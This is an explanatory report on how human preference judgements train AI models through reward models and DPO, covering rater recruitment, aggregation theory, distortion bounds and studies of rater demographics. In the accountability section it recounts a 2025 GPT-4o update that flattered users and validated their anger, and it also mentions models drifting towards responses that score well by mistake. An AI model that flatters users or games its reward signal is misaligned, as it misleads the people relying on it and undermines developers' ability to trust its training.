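# Who supplies the human feedback that adjusts AI models, and how that adjustment is held to account

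## How human judgements are turned into model behaviour

Preference-based adjustment is a stage of AI development in which the developer collects judgements about which of a model's responses are better, then trains the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers tried on Atari games in 2017 and which became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. This report uses "rater" for anyone who gives these judgements, though the industry also calls them annotators, labelers and AI trainers, among other names.

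By the time raters see a model, it can already write. The developer has trained it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the size of that corpus for its model Claude Opus 5 as more than ten trillion tokens, or word fragments. The developer has then shown the model examples of questions with good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. This still leaves choices that are harder to specify. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation they must give the next day. A brisk reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop worrying. A sympathetic one acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. Both give sound advice, and nobody has a formula for choosing between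 them, so the developer asks people which they prefer. Their preferences partly determine how the model responds to panicking users later.

### From a pair of responses to a trained model

The process starts with sampling, in which the developer has the model write two or more responses to a prompt. These should come from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently and judgements about one model's text transfer less well to another. Preference data therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, so developers buy it in rounds. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and describes a typical small contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded.

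A rater then reads the responses under written instructions and marks a preference. This mark only compares the responses shown, so the preferred one may still be wrong, and sometimes all of them are. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Its researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

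When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to aggregate their answers into one training target. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes two simple options, a single verdict (such as the majority's) and the share of votes on each side. Which one is right is a theoretical question that depends on whether raters stand in for the developer, supply evidence or hold some authority of their own. When only one rater sees each pair, aggregation happens in the next step, where one set of scores has to fit everybody's choices, and the developer may not notice it.

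That step is the fitting of a reward model. Raters can judge only a sliver of the conversations a model will have, so the developer trains a second network to extend their judgements to the rest. It is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, and it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The standard way to fit it uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

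P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1.10 gives three quarters, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

Two features of the formula matter to anyone who later examines a reward model. First, comparisons can reveal only differences in score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a high score on its own does not show that a response is good. Second, the score depends on the prompt and the response, with no term for the person who judged. The fitting procedure therefore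 treats two raters who firmly disagree exactly as it would treat one rater who wavers.

Once a reward model is in place, training can run for a while without raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a company post about a faulty update, describes how this reinforcement learning works. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal also affects the result, so the influence of any group of raters depends partly on a number the developer sets after they have finished work. Raters matter most where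 a program cannot check the answer. Programs often can for mathematics and similar tasks, and developers have put a growing share of their effort into training on such checks.

A reward model copies the raters' preferences imperfectly, so a model optimised hard against it drifts towards responses that score well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty, with strength β, that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. Lambert shows that the model that does best on this penalised score would give each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score before the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting version and the less the scores affect it.

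### One pair, two kinds of rater

An invented example shows how much the mix of raters can matter. Raters compare two replies to the panicking user, a sympathetic one (A) and a brisk one (B). Those in group X prefer A 80% of the time, and those in group Y prefer it 30% of the time. If 90% of the raters come from X, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits best when its probability that A wins equals that share, so the gap rA − rB is ln(0.75/0.25), or +1.10.

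The table shows the same calculation for other mixes. The last two columns apply the exp(r/β) rule to a model that started out equally likely to give either reply, ignoring any other replies.

| Raters from group X | A wins | Fitted gap, rA − rB | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | +1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
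| 10% | 35% | −0.62 | 35% | 0.2% |

The sign changes when group X falls below 40% of the pool. This results only from a difference in recruitment, since nobody in the example has changed their mind and every rater may have followed the instructions exactly.

The right-hand column is more troubling because a weak penalty turns a narrow majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Raters who split 55 to 45 yield a model that gives the sympathetic reply about 88% of the time. These numbers are idealised. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a real reward model has to fit a great many pairs with one set of parameters, so the figure in an actual product will probably differ. But the objective itself amplifies majorities in this way whenever β is below 1, even without a bug or a bad actor.

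A majority vote would hide some of this before the reward model is trained. If many raters judged the pair and the developer recorded only which response most of them preferred, the label would be the same for the 75% pool and the 55% pool.

One common check on a pool is rater agreement, which is how often raters judge the same item alike, beyond what chance would give. Krippendorff's alpha measures it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would predict. A low alpha can mean that the pool is divided into groups with different views, or that individual raters are undecided. In the half-and-half pool, two raters drawn at random would agree about the panicking user 50.5% of the time, but the rate would be the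 same if there were no groups and every rater had a 55% chance of choosing A. The developer needs to know who gave which judgement to distinguish the two cases.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its openly documented Tülu 3.

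The method comes from reading the exp(r/β) rule backwards. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by the rewards, then anyone who has both models can work out what the rewards must have been. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, it cancels. What is left is a loss that contains no reward model:

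loss = −log σ( β log[new(chosen)/old(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected)/old(rejected)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), "new" is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and "old" is the probability that its frozen starting version assigns to it. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the gap at the start.

The choice of raters still matters just as much. Each pair's update is weighted more heavily when the model's current ranking of the pair contradicts the rater's. In the pool where A wins 75% of comparisons, once the model's implied gap reaches +1.10, a judgement for A has a weight of 0.25 and a judgement for B a weight of 0.75. There are three times as many judgements for A, so the two groups have equal and opposite effects, and the gap settles at +1.10, the value that a separate reward model would have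 reached.

Much of DPO's appeal is that it is cheaper and easier to run. But training can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, so long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability may go to responses that no rater saw. Lambert considers the practical effect not well understood. DPO is also less convenient for an outside examiner, because the developer has no separate reward model to hand over. The examiner can recover the implied rewards only with access to the probabilities that both the finished model and its starting version assign to responses.

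### Where the judgements come from in 2026

Either method can use a pair from any source. Developers in 2026 use several sources of feedback, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. The sources differ in cost and quality and, though this gets less attention, in what is recorded about the person who made each judgement.

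Contract raters are the traditional source of human feedback, and Lambert reports that professional workforces still generate the datasets behind the most popular models. Developers usually hire them through data vendors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document released with the model, has a section on crowd workers. In the passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, Anthropic says that data work platforms supply people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert says a single human judgement costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, and a smaller contract about $500,000. The vendor pays the raters, so it presumably knows who they are, and it may know something about their working conditions. It is hard to establish how much of this information reaches the developer with the labels. Lambert calls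 data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of its corpus, but does not describe who expressed the preferences.

Developers pay experts for specialised work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "experienced professionals" who helped to create data representing real knowledge work. It has no separate entry for preference judgements, so a reader cannot tell whether these professionals compared responses, wrote them, or did both. Experts are hired for their credentials, which somebody must have checked, but the summary describes these people only as "experienced professionals".

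Product users judge responses for free, mostly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes by choosing between two responses shown side by side. A thumbs vote applies to a single response, so to use it in place of a comparison, the developer has to turn it into a score or use a training method designed for ratings of single responses. Anthropic stores the entire conversation around a thumbs vote for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a vote may allow the company to train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training in general. A developer can therefore have the full text of a conversation but no reliable information about the voter's age, job or location. Removing the link to the user's ID protects privacy, which is a good reason to do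 it, but it also makes it harder to check whether the people who vote resemble the people who use the product, or to tell a particular user what happened to their vote.

Members of public panels, by contrast, tend to write principles and leave a model to compare responses. Lambert describes an experiment in which outside groups drew up principles on their own and Anthropic trained a model on them. Panels also have the strongest reason of any source to keep a description of their members, because organisers cannot support a claim that a panel speaks for some public unless they can show who took part.

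Finally, AI judges apply criteria that people have written. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model receives a prompt, two responses and one or more principles from a written list, and picks the response that fits better. Developers then use its choice in training as they would a human rater's. A more recent variant uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria drawn up for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a user who wants five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten items include hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles, such as informative and engaging language. A judge model checks the response against the rubric, and the result serves as a reward signal. Often a model also writes the rubric, following a template from the developer's staff.

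An AI judgement costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI data has little noise but a lot of bias, and human data the reverse. One documented bias is that models favour their own responses. Companies still use human judgements and regard them as an advantage over competitors. When an AI judge is used instead, no person makes the individual comparisons, so recording the judge's demographics would be meaningless. The relevant people are the few who wrote the principles or the template, because their wording affects every comparison. A useful record would give the author and version of that text and the model that applied it.

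### Answering for a change

Here, accountability means that an identifiable party must use a record to explain a change in a model to someone entitled to ask, and that someone has the power to make that party correct the change. Each of these requirements excludes something that people often mistake for accountability.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It withdrew the version within days, published an account of what it had changed in training, and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". There was therefore an identifiable party, an explanation and a correction. But OpenAI gave the explanation voluntarily, using records that outsiders could not inspect, and decided for itself that the problem was serious enough to fix. Nothing in the episode suggests that a user or a rater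 could have compelled an answer if the company had decided otherwise. OpenAI was more candid than is usual in the industry, but its response does not meet the definition of accountability.

The definition also helps to settle who should give the explanation. In the example of the panicking user, no rater could have known that the model's manner would depend on the share of colleagues from group X. A vendor might have known the share, but not how much weight the developer would give that reward signal or how strong the penalty would be. Only the developer could see all of these, so the duty to explain falls most naturally on the developer.

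Whether the developer could meet this obligation depends on what records it kept. A provenance record states who gave a judgement, when, under which instructions, and which training run used it. Training doesn't require such a record. A file of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, is enough to fit a reward model or run DPO, but a developer who kept only that file could not later work out whether its raters fell above or below the 40% line.

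## Theory: what standing raters' judgements have and what aggregation does to them

Suppose a developer did keep such a record and learned from it that 90% of the raters who judged replies to the panicking user came from group X. Whether this is a fault depends on why the developer asked them. The developer recruited well if it wanted raters who share its taste for sympathetic replies, but its sample is badly skewed if it wanted to know what users like and users divide evenly between the two groups. Coyne sorts the possible reasons for following a rater's judgement into three models: extension, evidence and authority.

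### Three reasons to follow a rater

Under extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. A good rater answers as the designers would, and designers who disagree with an answer have no reason to keep it.

If raters' judgements are treated as evidence, the raters know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or what some community believes or prefers. The designers should ask an expert about doses, but to learn what a community finds offensive, they would normally ask a representative sample of its members, including those whose opinions they think are mistaken.

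When raters have authority, they make the decision. Their judgement gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the designers believe the judgement is wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater could have this authority, but he thinks a group might if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by it. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

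The models call for different choices at nearly every step:

| Model | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Designers' own answers, or rater agreement | A single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Rater agreement | Usually a single verdict |
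| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the above | The share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of the above | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual default |

The checking column covers the step where a developer can most easily go wrong. Low agreement between raters suggests sloppy work if they are all trying to apply company policy, but in a sample of the public it may accurately show that the public disagrees. A developer who then removes the outliers to raise the agreement figure discards the information it paid to collect.

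The models also explain why people talk past each other about rater diversity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that a mixed pool of raters catches errors a uniform one would miss, because people's social position affects what they notice. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy centred on male animals until more women entered the field. This is a good argument if raters supply evidence. Under the extension model, according to Coyne, complaints about a lack of diversity are misplaced, because a developer that wants its own views reproduced should expect raters who resemble its staff.

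Who answers for a bad result also depends on the model of the raters' role. Under extension the developer does, because the raters only applied its views. Under evidence the developer can say it had good reason to trust the raters, but it still has to defend how it chose them and what it asked. Under authority the panel shares responsibility for the decision itself. Coyne sees this as a possible argument for extension, which at least ensures that somebody remains responsible. He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer describes its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of their answers. Some of the blame then appears to shift to the raters, although the developer still has nearly all the power.

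### InstructGPT as a case of extension

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is Coyne's main example of extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and said for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the flagging and the ranking, and six out of seven for the writing, but used their judgement to make the final choice. A candidate who disagreed with them on more than a quarter of the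 items therefore risked rejection, whether the cause was carelessness or a different view of the matter.

The researchers kept control after hiring by writing the instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The paper acknowledges that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It adds that customers also had an influence because they wrote most of the prompts, and that they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. It does not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

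Earlier OpenAI projects worked in a similar way. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave Scale AI about 100 of their own comparisons to show what they wanted. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that raters agreed with the researchers' choices between summaries about 73% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%. For extension, agreement with the researchers is the right test, and the increase is encouraging because it suggests that some of the raters' departures from the researchers' view were noise that cancels out.

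But the researchers also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the "designers' view" that raters were supposed to extend was to a large extent several views. If the same was true of InstructGPT, one of its own researchers could have missed the 75% cut-off used to screen raters. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures give no evidence that screening produced a more uniform pool, but they don't prove that it failed, because it selected for agreement with the researchers rather than agreement among raters.

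Coyne finds InstructGPT inconsistent in places. It asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which makes sense if raters know something the researchers don't, as the evidence model assumes. Its instructions also told raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. A conscientious rater could have applied company policy, their own opinion or their neighbours', and the dataset would then mix answers to different questions. Anthropic's 2022 work had the opposite tendency. It let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which fits the evidence model, but it also ran a Slack channel for hard cases through which the researchers' opinions could reach the raters. Coyne regards these as minor faults, but they show how hard it is to tell afterwards which question a rater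 was answering.

### Splitting the work by dimension

Coyne recommends that developers stop asking for one overall preference and collect separate judgements on each quality they care about, using the model that suits it. Extension can be used for tone, because there is no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. Judgements about medication doses need evidence about facts. Whether it is offensive to repeat certain song lyrics is a question about community standards. He thinks that whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer is a matter for authority. For the panicking user, this would mean asking a psychologist whether the advice is sound and letting the company decide how warm the reply should be.

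I doubt that the sorting is as neutral as it looks.

The election has a well-documented winner, and Coyne assigns the question to authority because a refusal to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks a model should always state established facts would assign it to evidence, and the panel would then have nothing to decide. Separate pipelines also cost more, and their results can conflict. Coyne replies that any method ending in a single reward signal already weighs one quality against another, and that the weighting can itself be a matter for extension, evidence or authority. That is true, but the developer will choose among the three unless an outside body has the power to do so.

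A more basic objection to the authority model is that the developer recruits the raters, pays them and writes their instructions, so it is hard to see how they could have authority over it. Coyne answers that organisations can create roles with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A developer could choose the questions and the aggregation rule, then not interfere further.

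This reply shows that such an arrangement is possible, and paying raters does not rule it out, since jurors and legislators are paid too. But an agency is independent only to the extent that the government cannot easily dismiss its members or rewrite its decisions. Contract raters normally have no such protection. The developer can drop a rater who diverges, discard a batch, or give the resulting reward signal a low weight. The objection therefore succeeds against contract rating as InstructGPT practised it. To claim a panel's authority, a developer would need to give up those powers before seeing the answers and let outsiders check that it had.

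### Preference learning as a Borda count

Even well-chosen raters with clear instructions will disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies disagreements caused by hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater was and which instructions they followed. It proves that the usual Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

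The model fits best when each response's predicted wins against all rivals add up to the number of wins raters gave it. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by total wins.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows each response's total share of wins. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these results, with A set to zero.

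| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | +0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival by a majority, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted reward model predicts that 63% of raters will prefer B to A, but 45% do. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each response, the exp(r/β) rule raises the probability of B to 55% at β = 1 and to more than 99% at β = 0.1.

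B may well be the better choice, since it is everyone's first or second preference, while A comes last for 45% of raters. But the developer may never have chosen this rule, and its results depend on things that seem irrelevant. Without C, A would beat B 55 to 45, so including a response that every rater considers worse than B changes the winner. The theorem assumes that raters see every pair equally often. If they saw A against B five times as often as each of the other two pairs, A would come out slightly ahead. The developer decides which responses to sample and which pairs to show, so it can affect the outcome without changing any rater's judgement.

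Raters can also affect it by lying. If the 55% group reported A, C, B instead of its true ranking, B would fall to 0.90, C would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this incentive to misreport among the main implications of their result. It is probably a minor concern with contract raters, who rarely know what others will answer and have little at stake, but an organised group of product users might have more to gain.

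The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models do not meet these conditions, so their rankings will depart from exact Borda counts by an amount the theorem does not specify.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but little about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms low-income students.

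A better method of fitting the same data cannot fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an algorithm given only comparisons cannot always recover which response has the higher average utility, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores usually do put responses in the right order when raters' departures from the average, caused by hidden differences, are independent and have the same distribution for each response. Opinions about the Pell Grant fail this condition because the grant matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others. Underweighting strong preferences can also protect people, since a small group with extreme wishes may want something dangerous.

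In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users might get half the benefit they could have had.

Their model gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, on a scale that is comparable between people. Each user chooses between responses according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own utilities. The formula multiplies the difference in utility by a number s, which measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength β.) The analysis treats one prompt at a time, with unlimited data, and assumes that the people who compare responses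 are a random sample of the people whose welfare counts.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If a user picks their worst response over their best 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. For example, suppose that at this value of s, about 19% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A over any other response 99% of the time. The second group only slightly prefers the others, so it still chooses A 39% of the time. Together they choose A in half of its comparisons, and every other pair is also an even split, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08. If there are many other responses, a method that has to guess will nearly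 always miss A, and users will get less than half the average utility possible.

Nash learning from human feedback attains the bound. It treats the choice of model behaviour as a game between two players, each of whom picks a lottery over responses, and looks for a lottery that no permitted rival beats on average. RLHF does worse, even without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting version. RLHF's distortion is then at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 when s is 4.6. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s, and for some ways of drawing the pairs it is unbounded. In this analysis DPO is equivalent to RLHF and has the same problem.

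The exponential case needs an unusual set-up, in which raters see a very different mix of responses from the one the trained model produces. They almost always compare A and B with a third response, C, which the model is barely allowed to give. A tiny minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does and gets a higher score. Training therefore favours B over A, although most users prefer A. Developers who sample pairs from the current model at least partly avoid this mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes are identical. Their results are a reason to examine how a developer draws its pairs, but they do not establish that any existing chatbot gives its users only a fraction of the benefit it could.

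When each user gives two or more comparisons, the proof of the general bound covers only methods that meet a mild condition on how they treat a response that loses to every other response. RLHF and Nash learning both meet it. A more elaborate method might use the pattern in one person's answers to infer what that person cares strongly about, but only if the developer has recorded which answers came from the same person.

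### What social-choice proposals would change

Social choice is the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and several groups of researchers have proposed using it to design aggregation deliberately. Nash learning is one such proposal. In the example with three responses, it would always choose A, which a majority prefers to each rival, and C would no longer affect the result. Its guarantee concerns average utility, which can be high while one group does badly. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for success with a varied population.

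Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups. Their method lets the model respond differently to different users, and guarantees each group nearly the general bound on distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Groups may overlap, so one person can count as both a student and a parent. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, one per person, so the test shows that the method works on real differences in taste, but on a far smaller problem than a chatbot's.

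The developer must name the groups before training starts and must know which of them each user belongs to, in training and in use. That is hard to reconcile with removing the link between feedback and identity. A group that makes up 1% of users also requires ten times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up 10% to reach the same statistical error.

Other proposals make the developer's choice more explicit. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a system models each rater individually, and whoever runs it decides which groups should determine the answer and in what proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they trained it on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the responses explained 0.53 of the variation in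 scores, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds separately. A developer could therefore detect a hidden disagreement without having recorded its source, but would still have to find out who disagreed and decide whose view should count.

All of these methods start from raters' answers already collected. The developer still chooses the raters, their instructions, the responses they see and how far the model may move from its starting version. Coyne argues against relying on an aggregation rule alone, since many faults arise earlier, in recruitment and instructions. If OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with Nash learning, the judgements would still have come from about 40 contractors whom the researchers had picked partly for agreeing with them.

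## Studies of raters: how judgements vary and how stable they are

Replacing InstructGPT's 40 contractors with 40 other people would change the model only if the replacements judged differently. Researchers can look for such differences without training a chatbot by giving many people the same material and comparing their answers. The results depend on whether they compare groups, individuals, or the same person's answers at two different times.

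### Differences between groups

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited them through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race. On five-point scales, 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and another 506 rated the politeness of work emails. The rest answered reading-comprehension questions or rewrote emails to make them more polite. Nobody compared chatbot replies, so the study is indirect evidence about preference judgements, but chatbot raters also have to judge tone and offence.

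The table gives the average difference in rating between groups, after allowing for the items rated and the other characteristics. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Group and comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women, against men | −0.02* | −0.04 |
| Non-binary people, against men | −0.24 | −0.05* |
| Black raters, against Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
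| Hispanic or Latino raters, against Asian raters | −0.41 | +0.06* |
| White raters, against Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Ages 60–64, against 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree, against high school | −0.02* | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree, against high school | +0.05* | −0.14 |

Race and age mattered more than sex, and education mattered for ratings of politeness but not of offensiveness. Most of the differences were less than a third of a point.

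Background also affected the reading questions, which mostly had a right answer. Raters' answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how well the words they highlighted matched the official answer. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high-school education, and Black raters scored 0.09 lower than Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps to unequal schooling. A developer should treat wrong answers about a passage as errors, but disagreement over whether an email is rude as a difference of opinion.

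The significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. In the two rating tasks each person scored 50 items, and a strict rater tends to be strict about all 50. The regressions allow for differences between items but treat one person's 50 scores as though 50 people had given them. If lasting personal habits account for a tenth of the variation the regressions leave unexplained, the margins of error should be about 2.4 times as wide as reported. The gap between Black and Asian raters on offensiveness would no longer be statistically significant, but the effect of a college degree on politeness would still be significant.

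Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' original scores, which came from an earlier dataset. White raters' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' at about 0.4. They conclude that the original raters were probably White. But their study collected only 8.7 ratings per comment on average. If six of a comment's ratings came from White raters and one from a Black rater, the Black rater's single score would be much noisier than the White raters' average. At the level of rater agreement in their dataset (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), that extra noise would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if both groups saw offensiveness identically.

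### Differences between individuals

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the rating that a particular person would give a particular text. They combined POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings with three other datasets, for a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B to output a rating, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. They did this only to measure how predictable raters are, and nobody used the result to adjust a chatbot.

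One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's ID number, or both. On new texts rated by people in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID did not substantially improve them further. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

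To find out why demographics had helped at all with familiar people, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with raters whose combination was common. Nearly all the improvement came from the unique raters. For them, a description such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, a woman, a college degree" picks out one person, so the model could use it to identify her and draw on her earlier ratings.

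The two studies are compatible. Suppose people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, and the averages of two equally large groups are 0.3 points apart. The groups differ, but group membership explains only about 2% of the variance. A developer who fills a demographic quota controls that 2%, while the other 98% depends on which individuals are recruited, so two pools with identical demographics can still judge differently.

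Quotas are still useful because a larger pool averages out differences between individual raters but doesn't correct for a missing group. Suppose raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of half a point. In a pool of 40, chance in who is selected would typically move the pool's average by about 0.08. If Black raters make up 12% of the population and differ from White raters by the gap in POPQUORN, leaving them out would move the average by about 0.03. With 1,000 raters, the effect of chance falls to about 0.016, while the effect of leaving out Black raters stays the same. A quota therefore matters more for a large pool than for one the size of InstructGPT's.

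Groups also differ more on some kinds of content than these averages suggest. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' identity mattered most when the text was about that identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. They also acknowledge a conflicting result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse. All the raters in *Beyond Demographics* were from the United States, and the dataset on chatbot safety had only 104 of them, so a model had few examples from which to learn what any group has in common. The study is good evidence that four census-style questions are a poor substitute for knowing the rater, but weaker evidence that groups do not differ.

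### Whether the rater has a preference

Past ratings help predict a person's future ratings only if that person has a settled way of judging. When answers vary, the cause may be noise, non-attitudes or real disagreement. With noise, a rater has a preference, but a slip or misreading sometimes hides it. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but had to choose something. Real disagreement occurs between people who have different preferences and would each repeat their own answer if asked again tomorrow.

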